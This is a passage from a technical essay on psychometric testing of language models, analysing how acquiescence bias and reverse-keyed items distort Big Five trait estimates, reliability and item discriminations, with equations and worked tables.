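The last expression is the bias share, the fraction of the combined variation in trait and bias that comes from bias. For Neuroticism, the correlation between F and R is +0.68 among the models, which gives a bias share of 1.68/2 = 84%. Among people, the correlation is −0.82, which gives a bias share of 0.18/2 = 9%.

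| Trait | Correlation among models | Bias share (approx.) | Correlation among people | Bias share (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | 87% | −0.73 | 14% |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | 82% | −0.74 | 13% |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | 90% | −0.75 | 13% |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | 81% | −0.69 | 16% |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | 84% | −0.82 | 9% |

The correlations are uncertain with 56 models, but even the lowest limit of any 95% interval, +0.42 for Agreeableness, corresponds to a bias share of 71%. Any remaining noise in the averages pulls the correlations toward zero, which makes models and people look more alike than they are.

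Five models each gave the same number in response to all 300 items. They range from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to TildeOpen with 30 billion. Excluding them lowers the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, and the bias shares to roughly 78–87%. Leaving out the negated reverse-keyed items, as described earlier, has even less effect.

### The bias of a single model

The same two averages give an estimate of each respondent's trait and bias:

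$$\hat\theta=m+\frac{F-R}{2},\qquad \hat b=\frac{F+R}{2}-m$$

The bias estimate is half of Sühr and colleagues' agree bias. A model that answers 4 to everything has an estimated bias of 1 and an estimated trait level of 3. So a trait estimate near the midpoint, which many models have, doesn't show that a model is moderately neurotic or open.

Some models favor the high end of the scale and others the low end. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias isn't a side effect of training models to please users, because such training should push all models toward agreement. This counts against a uniform push, but developers train their models differently, and some may have pushed much harder than others. Each model's bias is stable, though more so across scales from the same questionnaire than between questionnaires and tasks.

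Larger open models had slightly less bias, but the correlations between the absolute size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count range from −0.14 to −0.25, and none is statistically significant. The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, significantly so on Agreeableness (p = .007) and Neuroticism (p = .028). Their bias matched the human median on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, was about twice the median on Openness and Extraversion, and was in between on Neuroticism.

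Meyer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even the most capable models lie outside the human range. Their evidence is that the average person has a mean absolute bias of 0.09 across 14 instruments, compared with 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open ones. Averaging over people is meant to remove noise, but it also cancels real biases in opposite directions, whereas each model's bias is counted in full.

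Much of people's bias can cancel out when it is averaged. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* reports an average acquiescence index of 2.95 among Brazilian school students, only 0.05 below the midpoint of the scale. But the standard deviation is 0.37, so a typical student is about 0.3 points away from the midpoint. The comparison with the median person is therefore fairer, even if noise inflates individual estimates a little. It suggests that the best models have about as much bias as people on some traits and more on others.

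### Why reverse-keyed items lower reliability

Researchers often cite a high Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, as evidence that a questionnaire works on language models. Meyer and colleagues found that they could predict an instrument's internal consistency among models almost entirely from its share of reverse-keyed items. Across the 29 instruments, this share correlates with the average inter-item correlation at −0.95 among models and −0.41 among people. It therefore accounts for 90% of the variance in consistency between instruments among models and 17% among people.

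On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas between 0.85 and 0.96, higher than people's. On balanced instruments, the correlation was close to zero and some alphas were negative, as low as −0.52 on one task.

In the response model, recoding turns an answer x to a reverse-keyed item into 2m − x. After recoding, the answer is θ + b plus noise for a forward-keyed item and θ − b plus noise for a reverse-keyed one. The change in the sign of b also affects the items' estimated discrimination. The covariance of two items is σ_θ² + σ_b² if they have the same keying and σ_θ² − σ_b² if they have opposite keying.

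For a scale with n items, of which a share p is reverse-keyed, the average covariance depends on the average of k_j k_l over all pairs of different items. The keyings add up to n(1 − 2p). Squaring this sum gives n²(1 − 2p)², which includes n products of an item with itself, each equal to 1. Subtracting those and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining products gives the average, so the average inter-item covariance after recoding is

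$$\bar c=\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2\cdot\frac{n(1-2p)^2-1}{n-1}$$

If all items are keyed in the same direction, the average covariance between two items' scores is σ_θ² + σ_b², so bias counts as much as the trait. For a balanced scale, it is σ_θ² − σ_b²/(n − 1). Bias then slightly lowers consistency, because each item is paired with n/2 items of the opposite keying but only n/2 − 1 of its own.

The following table shows Cronbach's alpha for a ten-item scale. Trait and bias have a combined variance of 1, and noise has a variance of 0.64, which gives the average correlation of 0.61 on a scale without reverse-keyed items.

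| Reverse-keyed items | Bias share 9% | Bias share 84% | Bias share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.40 | −0.64 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.30 | −1.74 |

Without reverse-keyed items, alpha is excellent whether the respondents differ mostly in neuroticism or only in how much they tend to agree with any item. With five reverse-keyed items, alpha is still excellent if response bias is as rare as it is among people.

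A negative alpha on a balanced scale requires σ_b² to be more than n − 1 times σ_θ². The bias share must exceed 90% with ten items and 98% with 60. Negative alphas are therefore most likely on short instruments where models hardly differ in the trait. On a long scale, a small average correlation between items can still produce a respectable alpha. With 60 items, an average correlation of 0.05 gives an alpha of 0.76.

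People can also produce high alphas without any trait. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias, Ponce and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which Maul asked people to rate meaningless placeholder text, and items that consisted only of a number. Alpha was 0.96 both times. When Arias and colleagues ran a similar experiment with invented adjectives, the answers fitted a single factor almost perfectly. They then found three groups of respondents, who mostly chose the middle, mostly disagreed, or answered more or less at random.

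The 29 instruments differ in more than their keying. A trait in the IPIP-NEO-300 has 60 items on six different aspects, so its items should correlate less than those of a short scale about one kind of risk. But people's consistency on the same instruments fell much less, so varied content can explain only part of the decline among models. In one gambling task, the position of the risky option coincides with whether the gambles involve gains or losses, so a model that is cautious about gains and risk-seeking about losses would look biased toward one position.

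The prompting procedure had little effect on the correlation, which ranged from −0.83 to −0.95 across the ten conditions that Meyer and colleagues tested. In some conditions, the prompt for each item included a real person's answers to the earlier items. Splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters changed the correlation by at most 0.09.

### How much bias reaches the total score

The bias share describes variation in the raw averages F and R, but researchers usually publish a total score over all items after recoding. Averaged over n items and ignoring noise, that score is

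$$\theta+(1-2p)\,b$$

The Neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so 1 − 2p is 0.1 and the variance of the bias is multiplied by 0.1², or 0.01. With a bias share of 84%, the trait contributes 0.16 to the score's variance and bias contributes 0.0084, which is 5% of the total.

The same calculation gives a very different result for Johnson's 120-item version of the questionnaire, where 71% of the Neuroticism items are forward-keyed and bias would make up about 48% of the variance in scores. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, bias would make up the full 84%. The title of Meyer and colleagues' paper, which calls psychological profiles "largely a measurement artifact", is therefore more accurate for unbalanced scales than for the nearly balanced questionnaire that the 84% comes from.

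Even on a balanced scale, bias remains in the individual answers. According to *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, a statistical model of people's answers to that balanced questionnaire needed to include acquiescence.

Researchers can also change a model's profile by choosing which items to use. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on neuroticism if the questionnaire contains only forward-keyed items, and 2 if it contains only reverse-keyed ones. Meyer and colleagues scored the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately for the 14 instruments that have both. The gap between the two scores is twice the absolute bias. Every model had a larger gap than the average person, and the mean bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality questionnaire (0.30). To explain the difference between instruments, the researchers suggest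 that training data may contain more text about personality tests and how people answer them.

### Assumptions behind the bias share

Weak reverse-keyed items can make bias look more important than it is, because the response model assumes that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items depend on the trait equally strongly. Suppose the reverse-keyed items depend on the trait only a fifth as strongly as the forward-keyed items, and that the trait has a variance of 1 and the bias a variance of 0.2. The covariance of F and R is then 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and the formula gives a bias share of 50%, although the true share is 17%.

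But they can't produce a positive correlation by themselves. Without any bias, the covariance would be positive only if models answered reverse-keyed items in the wrong direction, so that models that agree with "I worry about things" also agree with "I keep my cool" because they misunderstand it. To explain correlations between +0.61 and +0.81, such misreadings would have to be very common and also occur in items without a negation.

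Bias may also differ between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. If reverse-keyed items produced only half as much acquiescence, a true bias share of 84% would be underestimated as 71%.

Studies of people often relax the assumption about the trait. Aichholzer (2014), in *Random intercept EFA of personality scales*, estimated a separate loading for every item on every trait and added a bias that shifts all of a person's answers equally. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* points out that this approach only makes sense for scales with reverse-keyed items. In a random sample of German adults, the bias explained 2.8% of the variance in answers to one Big Five questionnaire and 7.5% in another.

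These percentages are shares of a total that includes noise, so they look lower than the 9–16% for people in Meyer and colleagues' study. If trait and bias together account for a third of the variance in single answers, a bias share of 9–16% corresponds to 3–5% of the total, which is in the same range as Aichholzer's percentages. Fitting Aichholzer's model to the IPIP-NEO-300 would require 1,500 trait loadings, far too many to estimate from 56 language models.

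The assumption that trait and bias are independent matters less. If they are correlated, the correlation cancels out of Cov(F, R), so the sign of the covariance still shows which has the larger variance. The correlation affects only the conversion to a percentage, because F and R no longer have equal variances. For example, if trait and bias correlate at 0.5 and the true bias share is 75%, the formula gives 78%.

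A tendency that all respondents share, such as firmly rejecting unflattering statements, shifts F and R by constants. This leaves their covariance unchanged but shifts every estimate of an individual model's bias. The evidence that models differ in bias is therefore stronger than the evidence that a particular model leans toward the low end. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their framework omits item difficulty and any preference for extreme or middle answers. They say that estimating these too would place further demands on the design of the questionnaire.

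### Ten proprietary models and one answer per item

The ten proprietary models are the most capable in the study, but they are too few to test separately. Their correlations between F and R were positive but weaker than those of the open models. With ten respondents, a correlation of +0.3, for example, has a 95% interval from −0.41 to +0.78, or a bias share between 30% and 89%. The proprietary models also answered under only one prompting condition, so the checks on option order and context apply only to open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Meyer and colleagues therefore treat the results for proprietary models as descriptive.

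The researchers set the temperature to zero, so each model always gave its most probable answer, which can hide differences between models. One model might give "neutral" a probability of 45% and "agree" 40%, while another gives "neutral" 45% and "disagree" 40%, and both would answer 3 ("neutral"). Over 60 items, some of these differences should show up in the scores, because a model's two most probable answers won't be the same on every item, but small differences in the trait could still be lost.

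Meyer and colleagues reply that sampling answers at random changes results only slightly in related work, and that an effect as large as theirs is unlikely to depend on it. They cite *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026), which compared word ratings from ten open models with people's ratings. Averages of five sampled ratings correlated better with human ratings than single ratings at temperature zero did, by 0.032 on average. The difference is small but appeared for all ten models. However, it concerns similarity to people, and sampling could affect a bias share differently. It is more relevant that the link between keying and consistency remained in the conditions where Meyer and colleagues read the models' answer probabilities instead of their written answers.

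### Do the models differ in personality at all?

A bias share of 84% can arise because models differ a lot in bias or because they barely differ in the trait. If models varied in bias as much as people do, a share of 84% on Neuroticism would mean that the standard deviation of their trait levels is about a seventh of the human one. The open models' biases are larger than people's, so both causes probably contribute.

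Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Personality Without Persons?* that trait differences between models are small. They gave 244 models from 49 families a Big Five questionnaire adapted for language models, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. They also compared models before and after alignment training (training to behave as developers intend) and found that it shifted scores toward socially desirable traits.

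If developers push all their models toward the same friendly, calm and conscientious character, the average trait level changes but the models do not become more different. They may become more alike as their answers approach the end of the scale. Meyer and colleagues argue that social desirability would appear as trait variance, but this holds only if some models show more of it than others.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reports that differences between 11 leading models accounted for 24% to 52% of the variance in Big Five scores, much more than Zierahn and colleagues' 3%. The rest came from running each model with different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts (instructions given before a conversation). The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because each depends on what else varied in the study. The order of the models was stable across settings,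 but this could reflect bias as well as personality, because a model that tends to agree may do so at every temperature.

Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with the questionnaires or the models. An item such as "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a social life, and models might show clearer dispositions on items that apply to them. Questionnaires like the one in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* are based on this idea. Meyer and colleagues also warn against concluding too early that language models have no dispositions.

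### Differences that are not bias

Kriegmair and Wulff looked for such differences in word ratings instead of statements about the self. Their ten models rated up to 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how positive, concrete, funny or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times, which produced 74.9 million ratings in total. For word i, model j and repetition r, the statistical model is

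$$y_{ijr}=\mu+\tau_i+\beta_j+\iota_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijr}$$

where μ is the overall average, τ_i is the models' consensus about the word (not a threshold, as in the graded response model), β_j is the model's bias, ι_ij is its idiosyncrasy, and ε_ijr is noise. Suppose the models give "thunder" an average rating of 5 on some scale, and one model usually rates words half a point higher than the others do. If it gives "thunder" a 7, half a point of the difference is bias and the remaining 1.5 points are idiosyncrasy, provided the model repeats the answer.

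On average, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. The researchers also simulated ratings with no idiosyncrasy to check that the method doesn't create it out of noise, and the estimates stayed below 0.033%.

Each model's deviations also formed a pattern across scales. The researchers predicted a model's deviations on one scale from deviations on the other 13, and the model's own deviations were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictive as another model's.

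This is compatible with the high bias shares in Meyer and colleagues' study. In their response model, a trait is one pattern of deviations, in which a respondent scores higher on all forward-keyed items and lower on all reverse-keyed ones, while idiosyncrasy can take any pattern. A language model that always agrees with "I worry about things" but with no other item about anxiety has a stable peculiarity, which their equation counts as noise. Models can therefore differ in many stable ways without differing much in neuroticism. The percentages also have different denominators, since the 16.9% is out of all variance in the ratings and the bias share is out of trait and bias variance only.

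Kriegmair and Wulff conclude that response biases can't explain the idiosyncrasy, but their equation removes only a uniform shift. If two words have consensus ratings of 2 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, a model that tends toward extreme answers might rate them 1 and 7. Its average is still 4, so it shows no uniform shift, and both deviations count as idiosyncrasy. This tendency is unlikely to explain all of the idiosyncrasy, because the deviations it produces depend on the consensus ratings, so other models' deviations should predict them about as well as the model's own.

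## What a response bias does to the discrimination of reverse-keyed items

In one survey of preschool children, reverse-keyed items had about a third less discrimination than forward-keyed ones. Among language models, most of the variation in answers to a Big Five questionnaire comes from response bias. Response bias alone could lower the discrimination of reverse-keyed items in people and turn it negative in models, even if every item measures the trait equally well. Neither Gilbert and colleagues nor Meyer and colleagues make this argument, but it follows from Meyer and colleagues' response model when a researcher fits a model with one latent dimension to respondents who differ in both the trait and response bias.

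### One dimension for two kinds of difference

In the response model, recoding gives the trait θ the same sign in every item but gives the bias b opposite signs in forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so forward-keyed items measure θ + b and reverse-keyed items measure θ − b. The model assumes that the trait affects every item equally strongly, so no item is a better measure of it than any other.

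The graded response model and the ordinary one-factor model describe each respondent with a single number. The researcher may call that number neuroticism, but the software estimates it only from the answers, by finding the dimension that best accounts for how they vary together. As before, the covariance between two items is σ_θ² + σ_b² if they have the same keying and σ_θ² − σ_b² if they have opposite keying.

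Without bias, these covariances are equal, and all items get the same loading. If bias varies less than the trait, items with opposite keying still have a positive covariance, but a smaller one than items with the same keying. The dimension then lies closer to the larger group of items, and the smaller group gets lower loadings. If bias varies more than the trait, items with opposite keying have a negative covariance. A single dimension can reproduce this only if one group has positive loadings and the other has negative ones.

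### Seven forward-keyed items and three reverse-keyed ones

Take a ten-item scale with seven forward-keyed items. Let trait and bias have a combined variance of 1, of which bias makes up a share s, so that two items with opposite keying have a covariance of c = 1 − 2s. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the items that captures the most variance. Leaving out the noise, all forward-keyed items have the same loading f on it and all reverse-keyed items the same loading r. The two loadings satisfy

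$$7f+3c\,r=\lambda f,\qquad 7c\,f+3r=\lambda r$$

where λ is the variance that the component captures. Solving for the ratio gives

$$\frac{r}{f}=\frac{-4+\sqrt{16+84c^2}}{6c}$$

When the bias share is 15%, near the top of the human range in Meyer and colleagues' study, c is 0.7 and the reverse-keyed items have 0.85 times the loading of the forward-keyed ones. When the share is 84%, the models' figure for Neuroticism, c is −0.68 and the loading ratio is −0.83.

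| Bias share | Ratio of loadings, 7 + 3 items | Ratio of discriminations, 7 + 3 items | Ratio of loadings, 5 + 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 70% | −0.59 | −0.43 | −1 |
| 84% | −0.83 | −0.70 | −1 |

The discrimination column assumes a noise variance of 0.64, as in the earlier example of Cronbach's alpha. Discriminations differ more than loadings because an item with a lower loading also has more unexplained variance. A bias share of 15% is therefore enough to cut discrimination by 28% in items that measure the trait well.

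The exact loading ratios depend on the fitting method. A least-squares factor analysis, which ignores each item's covariance with itself, gives 0.81 and −0.80 instead of 0.85 and −0.83, so the signs stay the same.

On a balanced scale, response bias causes no difference in discrimination between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items as long as it varies less than the trait. When bias accounts for more than 50% of the combined variance of trait and bias, the discriminations of all the reverse-keyed items turn negative at once. At exactly 50%, the data do not determine whether the analysis recovers the trait or the bias.

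So the modest loss in people and the reversal in models could have the same cause, with the bias share below one half in people and above it in models. Bias also raises the loadings of the larger group of items. In the example with a share of 15%, every item has a true trait loading of 0.92, but the estimates are 0.98 for forward-keyed items and 0.83 for reverse-keyed items. Gilbert and colleagues note that their results could equally well be read as showing that positive framing inflates discrimination. If bias is the cause, both readings are partly right.

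The reversal also changes what the estimated θ means. With seven forward-keyed items and a bias share of 84%, bias accounts for about 96% of the variance in the first component's scores (again leaving out noise), compared with 46% for a plain sum of the recoded answers. The difference is largest on a balanced scale, where the sum contains no bias and the first component contains only bias. A researcher who replaces a plain sum with a more sophisticated one-dimensional model can therefore stop measuring the trait altogether.

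Balanced keying protects only the sum score from acquiescence. De la Fuente and Abad (2020) warn in *Comparing Methods for Modeling Acquiescence in Multidimensional Partially Balanced Scales* that including negatively keyed items doesn't ensure a covariance structure free from acquiescence.

### Testing the prediction on people

If bias varies less than the trait, this account predicts that items with the less common keying will discriminate less. The bias share affects the size of the difference but not its direction. The four surveys of preschool children allow a test because only one has more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items. The predictions below assume a bias share of 15% and the same noise as before.

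| Survey | Forward-keyed + reverse-keyed items | Predicted ratio of discriminations | Estimated ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion Regulation Checklist (ERC) | 9 + 14 | 1.21 | 1.17 (0.96 to 1.42) |
| Preschool Learning Behaviors Scale (PLBS) | 6 + 23 | 1.58 | 0.86 (0.71 to 1.05) |
| Social Competence and Behavior Evaluation (SCBE) | 10 + 20 | 1.33 | 0.77 (0.65 to 0.92) |
| Social Skills Improvement System (SSIS) | 46 + 30 | 0.83 | 0.67 (0.61 to 0.74) |

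The prediction is close for the ERC. For the SSIS, it correctly gives a loss, but only about half the observed size, and producing the whole loss would take a bias share of roughly 26%. For the PLBS and the SCBE, the predicted direction is wrong, and no bias share below one half would correct it. Response bias therefore can't be the whole explanation in people. Differences in subject between the two kinds of item probably matter more on the SCBE, and may account for part of the loss on the SSIS too.

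Zhang, Noor and Savalei (2016) also give a reason to doubt that bias explains everything (*Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure*). They rewrote an 18-item scale about how much people enjoy thinking, in versions that ranged from no reverse-worded items to only reverse-worded items. Some versions used negations and others used polar opposites. The number of reverse-worded items affected the factor structure, as the bias account predicts. The type of reversal also affected it, which bias alone doesn't explain, because a tendency to agree with everything should affect "I don't enjoy thinking" and "I find thinking tedious" alike.

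Items can also have negative discriminations after recoding when people answer the questionnaire. In addition to the model with wording factors, Zeng and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional graded response model to the two mixed versions of their questionnaire on learning burnout. Many items still had negative discriminations after recoding, whereas almost none did in the versions with only positive or only negative wording. A strong response bias would produce this pattern, since it can oppose the trait only when a scale contains both keyings. A mixture of two loosely related attitudes is less likely to produce it, because it would leave correlations near zero rather than negative.

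When a questionnaire measures several traits, response bias can form its own dimension even if it varies much less than the traits do, because it affects every item and each trait affects only some. The *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* study found such a dimension among Brazilian school students. Without a correction for acquiescence, one factor had positive loadings for negatively keyed items and negative loadings for positively keyed ones, and Amity, one of the intended skill domains, did not appear. The students' average bias was close to zero, so only differences in bias between students can have caused this.

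### Why a model of ln(a) cannot find a reversal

Gilbert and colleagues model the logarithm of the discrimination, so every estimate of it is positive, whatever the value of γ1. Their model can describe a loss of 30% or 99%, but not a loss of 170%, which would make the discrimination negative.

Suppose a researcher applies the log model to the ten-item scale with a bias share of 84%. A model with free signs would give discriminations of about 2.1 for the forward-keyed items and −1.5 for the reverse-keyed ones. In the log model, the seven forward-keyed items still determine the dimension, and the best available value for the other three is just above zero. If the estimate is 0.05, γ1 is about −3.7, and the researcher reports that the reverse-keyed items have lost 98% of their discrimination, although they discriminate strongly in the wrong direction along the estimated dimension. The likelihood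 sets no lower limit on γ1, so the reported value depends largely on the prior.

On a balanced scale the constraint creates a different problem, because two solutions fit equally well. Either the forward-keyed items have high discriminations and the reverse-keyed ones are near zero, or the other way round. Bayesian software usually runs several chains of random draws from different starting points, and some chains may end up at one solution and some at the other. The researcher would notice that the chains disagree, but might mistake this for a technical fault.

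Simple correlations can distinguish useless items from reversed ones. If the three reverse-keyed items were noise, they would correlate with nothing. In the example, after recoding, they correlate at 0.61 with each other and at −0.41 with the forward-keyed items. A fitted model that puts their discriminations near zero can't reproduce either number. Bürkner recommends simulating new answers from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. Comparing the correlations in this way would show the mismatch.

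Gilbert and colleagues also fitted ordinary graded response models in a program called mirt before turning to the log model. Zeng and colleagues got negative discriminations from mirt, so this first step can detect a reversal. Nothing suggests a reversal in the SSIS, since its reverse-keyed items have an average discrimination far above zero.

A mistake in the key would be just as hard to see in the log model. In Gilbert and colleagues' list of items, "Negotiates solutions to conflicts with other children" is labeled "Negative", although it describes a social skill. This is probably only a slip in the list, because the published totals of 10 positive and 20 negative SCBE items are right only if this one counts as positive. But if the researchers had recoded it by mistake, the item would have looked weak rather than wrongly scored.

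There is a fairly easy repair. Gilbert and colleagues mention earlier models for yes-or-no items that are additive in the discrimination itself:

$$a_i=\gamma_0+\gamma_1\cdot\text{negative}_i+\zeta_i$$

With γ0 = 2.1 and γ1 = −3.6, the reverse-keyed items have a discrimination of −1.5. Such a model would recover the reversal if the researcher fixed the sign of only one clearly worded item. Its estimates still wouldn't show whether the reverse-keyed items are poor measures of neuroticism, because its single dimension is mostly something other than neuroticism.

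### Giving the bias its own dimension

To find out whether reverse-keyed items are worse measures of the trait itself, a researcher needs a statistical model that contains both the trait and the bias. The most direct choice is a graded response model with two dimensions, fitted to the answers before recoding:

$$P(y\ge k\mid\theta,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i\theta+g_i b-d_{ik})}}$$

Here g_i is the item's discrimination for bias, and d_ik sets the threshold. All the g_i are positive, because a respondent who tends to agree gives higher answers to every item. The a_i are positive for forward-keyed items and negative for reverse-keyed ones. If the a_i of the reverse-keyed items are closer to zero than those of the forward-keyed items, the reverse-keyed items really are weaker measures of the trait.

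In *The Impact and Consequences of Correcting for Acquiescence*, Hernández-Dorado, Ferrando and Vigil-Colet (2025) describe a linear version of this model that assumes that trait and bias are uncorrelated and that the scale is balanced. The items' trait loadings then add up to zero, so the sum of a person's raw answers mainly reflects bias. The researchers also warn about pairs of items with nearly the same wording. Answers to such a pair stay correlated after accounting for the trait, and the bias dimension tends to absorb that correlation, which can make the items appear to provoke more acquiescence than they do.

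The model also needs items of both keyings to separate θ from b. *Controlling Acquiescence Bias with Multidimensional IRT Modeling* compares this kind of model with adding up the item scores on a balanced scale, and notes that researchers sometimes ignore whether the corrected scores are valid.

The random-intercept factor model is simpler. Respondent j's raw answer to item i is

$$y_{ij}=\mu_i+b_j+\lambda_i\theta_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

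where μ_i is the item's average and λ_i its loading on the trait. Bias shifts all of a respondent's answers by the same amount, so the model needs only one additional parameter, the variance of b. Like the two-dimensional model, it leaves each λ_i free, so a reverse-keyed item can turn out to be a good measure or a poor one. It assumes that all items provoke the bias equally and that bias is unrelated to the trait.

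That one parameter can make a large difference. In Aichholzer's data on German adults, adding it raised the similarity (1 is a perfect match) between the estimated loadings on one Big Five questionnaire and the intended pattern from .73 to .90. On the other questionnaire, where bias was smaller, similarity rose from .78 to .84. According to Hernández-Dorado and colleagues, comparisons of methods usually favour the random intercept, but more because it is easy to use than because it works better.

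A better fit doesn't prove that the extra dimension is acquiescence. Suppose forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items measured two traits, say anxiety and a lack of calm, with a correlation of 0.7. If all items had equally strong loadings, the covariances would be exactly the same as for one trait with a bias share of 15%. Both explanations are plausible for people. Bias is the more natural explanation for the models, because their share of 84% would correspond to a correlation of −0.68 between the two traits, meaning that more anxious models also tend to be calmer.

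A better fit does not mean better scores either. In *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021) simulated respondents who were careless, had trouble comparing an item with their own beliefs, or tended to agree. The random-intercept model fitted excellently no matter how much of this behavior they added, but it estimated the respondents' true trait levels no better than a model that ignored the problem.

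An example in the same paper suggests one reason. On a balanced ten-item scale with answers from 1 to 4, one respondent should score 14 and another 36. When half of their answers go wrong in any of the three ways, both score between 24 and 26. This removes most of the original difference, and subtracting the same amount from every answer can't restore it. A researcher can still use the model to study the items, but shouldn't expect it to correct the personality profile of an individual language model.

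In the bifactor model that Zeng and colleagues used, the general factor and the two wording factors are assumed to be uncorrelated. After recoding, a tendency to agree raises scores on one kind of item and lowers them on the other, so the two wording factors could represent it only if they had a perfect negative correlation. The general factor therefore has to account for the negative covariances between the two kinds of item, which gives it loadings of opposite sign. This may have happened in the original version of the burnout questionnaire, where the average discriminations on the general factor had opposite signs for the two kinds of item. If so, the general factor mostly represented bias instead of attitudes to learning.

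All these models treat bias as a shift. *A new model for Acquiescence* (Plieninger and Heck, 2018) instead treats each agreement as coming either from the trait or from acquiescence. A respondent who acquiesces half the time reveals their trait in only the other half of their answers, so forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items both become less informative about that person. The two approaches differ most for a language model that answers 5 to every item. The shift model assigns it a trait level of exactly 3 and a bias of 2. Under a model like Plieninger and Heck's, the language model could be acquiescing every time, and its trait level would be unknown, which seems closer to the truth.

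### How many language models would be enough

For a Neuroticism scale of 60 items with five answer options, the two-dimensional graded response model has 60 trait discriminations, 60 bias discriminations and 240 thresholds. Meyer and colleagues' 56 models provide 3,360 answers to estimate these 360 parameters. The random-intercept model has fewer parameters, but ordinary maximum-likelihood factor analysis doesn't work with fewer respondents than items, because the covariance matrix can't be inverted.

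In Ikeda's simulations of a one-dimensional graded response model with ten items and five answer options, estimated discriminations were typically off by 0.24 with 500 respondents and by 0.14 with 1,500, for true values between 0.5 and 2.5. If the square-root rule holds for so small a sample, the error with 56 respondents would be about 0.7. Additional dimensions make the estimates less accurate. When Zeng and colleagues simulated 250 respondents, the estimated parameters correlated above .92 with the true ones in the one-dimensional model, but only above .85 in the bifactor model.

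Leaving out the second dimension doesn't solve this problem. Jiang and colleagues cite simulations by De Ayala in which fitting a one-dimensional model to multidimensional data made the estimated discriminations substantially less accurate.

A researcher could simplify the question by giving all forward-keyed items one trait loading, λ_F, and all reverse-keyed items another, λ_R, ignoring the sign. If the trait has a variance of 1 and bias affects every item equally, the raw answers have only three different covariances, for two forward-keyed items, two reverse-keyed items and one of each:

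$$C_{FF}=\lambda_F^2+\sigma_b^2,\qquad C_{RR}=\lambda_R^2+\sigma_b^2,\qquad C_{FR}=\sigma_b^2-\lambda_F\lambda_R$$

Subtracting the last from the other two removes the bias, and dividing the results gives

$$\frac{\lambda_R}{\lambda_F}=\frac{C_{RR}-C_{FR}}{C_{FF}-C_{FR}}$$

Suppose C_FF is 1 and bias accounts for 84% of the systematic variance in the forward-keyed items. If the reverse-keyed items measure the trait equally well, C_RR is also 1 and C_FR is 0.68, which gives a ratio of 0.32/0.32 = 1. If they measure it half as strongly, C_RR is 0.88 and C_FR is 0.76, which gives a ratio of 0.12/0.24 = 0.5. The formula is right in both cases. A one-dimensional model would give negative discriminations in both.

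The two cases are hard to tell apart in a small sample. The gap between C_FF and C_RR is 0 in the first and 0.12 in the second, but with 56 respondents its standard error is 0.15 to 0.20, even with enough items that noise no longer matters. The models differ so little in the trait that good and bad measures of it produce nearly the same answers. Reducing the standard error to 0.06, half the gap, could take about 600 independent models. Zierahn and colleagues tested only 244 models, and those came from just 49 families.

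## Reverse-keyed items when a model is assigned a personality

A researcher who uses only default answers might need hundreds of independent models to find out how well reverse-keyed items measure a trait. It is much easier to tell one model to answer as a nervous person and then as a calm one, and check whether its answers to both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items change accordingly. Psychologists use the same idea, known-groups validation, when they check that patients with an anxiety disorder score higher on a new anxiety scale than other people do.

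### Assigning the trait instead of estimating it

Suppose a model answers many items like "I worry about things" (forward-keyed for neuroticism) and "I keep my cool" (reverse-keyed), once as a nervous person and once as a calm person. The table gives its average answers before recoding, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the model does | "Worry" items: nervous, calm | "Cool" items: nervous, calm | Nervous minus calm |
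|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the description to every item | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | +2, −2 |
| Does the same, but leans toward agreement | 4.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 4.5 | +2, −2 |
| Applies it less strongly to reversed items | 4, 2 | 2.5, 3.5 | +2, −1 |
| Overlooks the reversal | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | +2, +2 |
| Ignores the description and agrees | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |

The first two rows have the same differences, because a bias that all of a model's personas share cancels out. With more than two personas, the researcher can fit a line for each item,

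$$x_{ij}=\alpha_j+\beta_j z_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where z_i is the trait level assigned to persona i. The slope β_j should be positive for forward-keyed items and negative for reverse-keyed ones, and a shared bias affects only α_j. The researcher knows z_i and doesn't have to infer it from the answers, so response bias can't take the trait's place as it can in a one-dimensional model.

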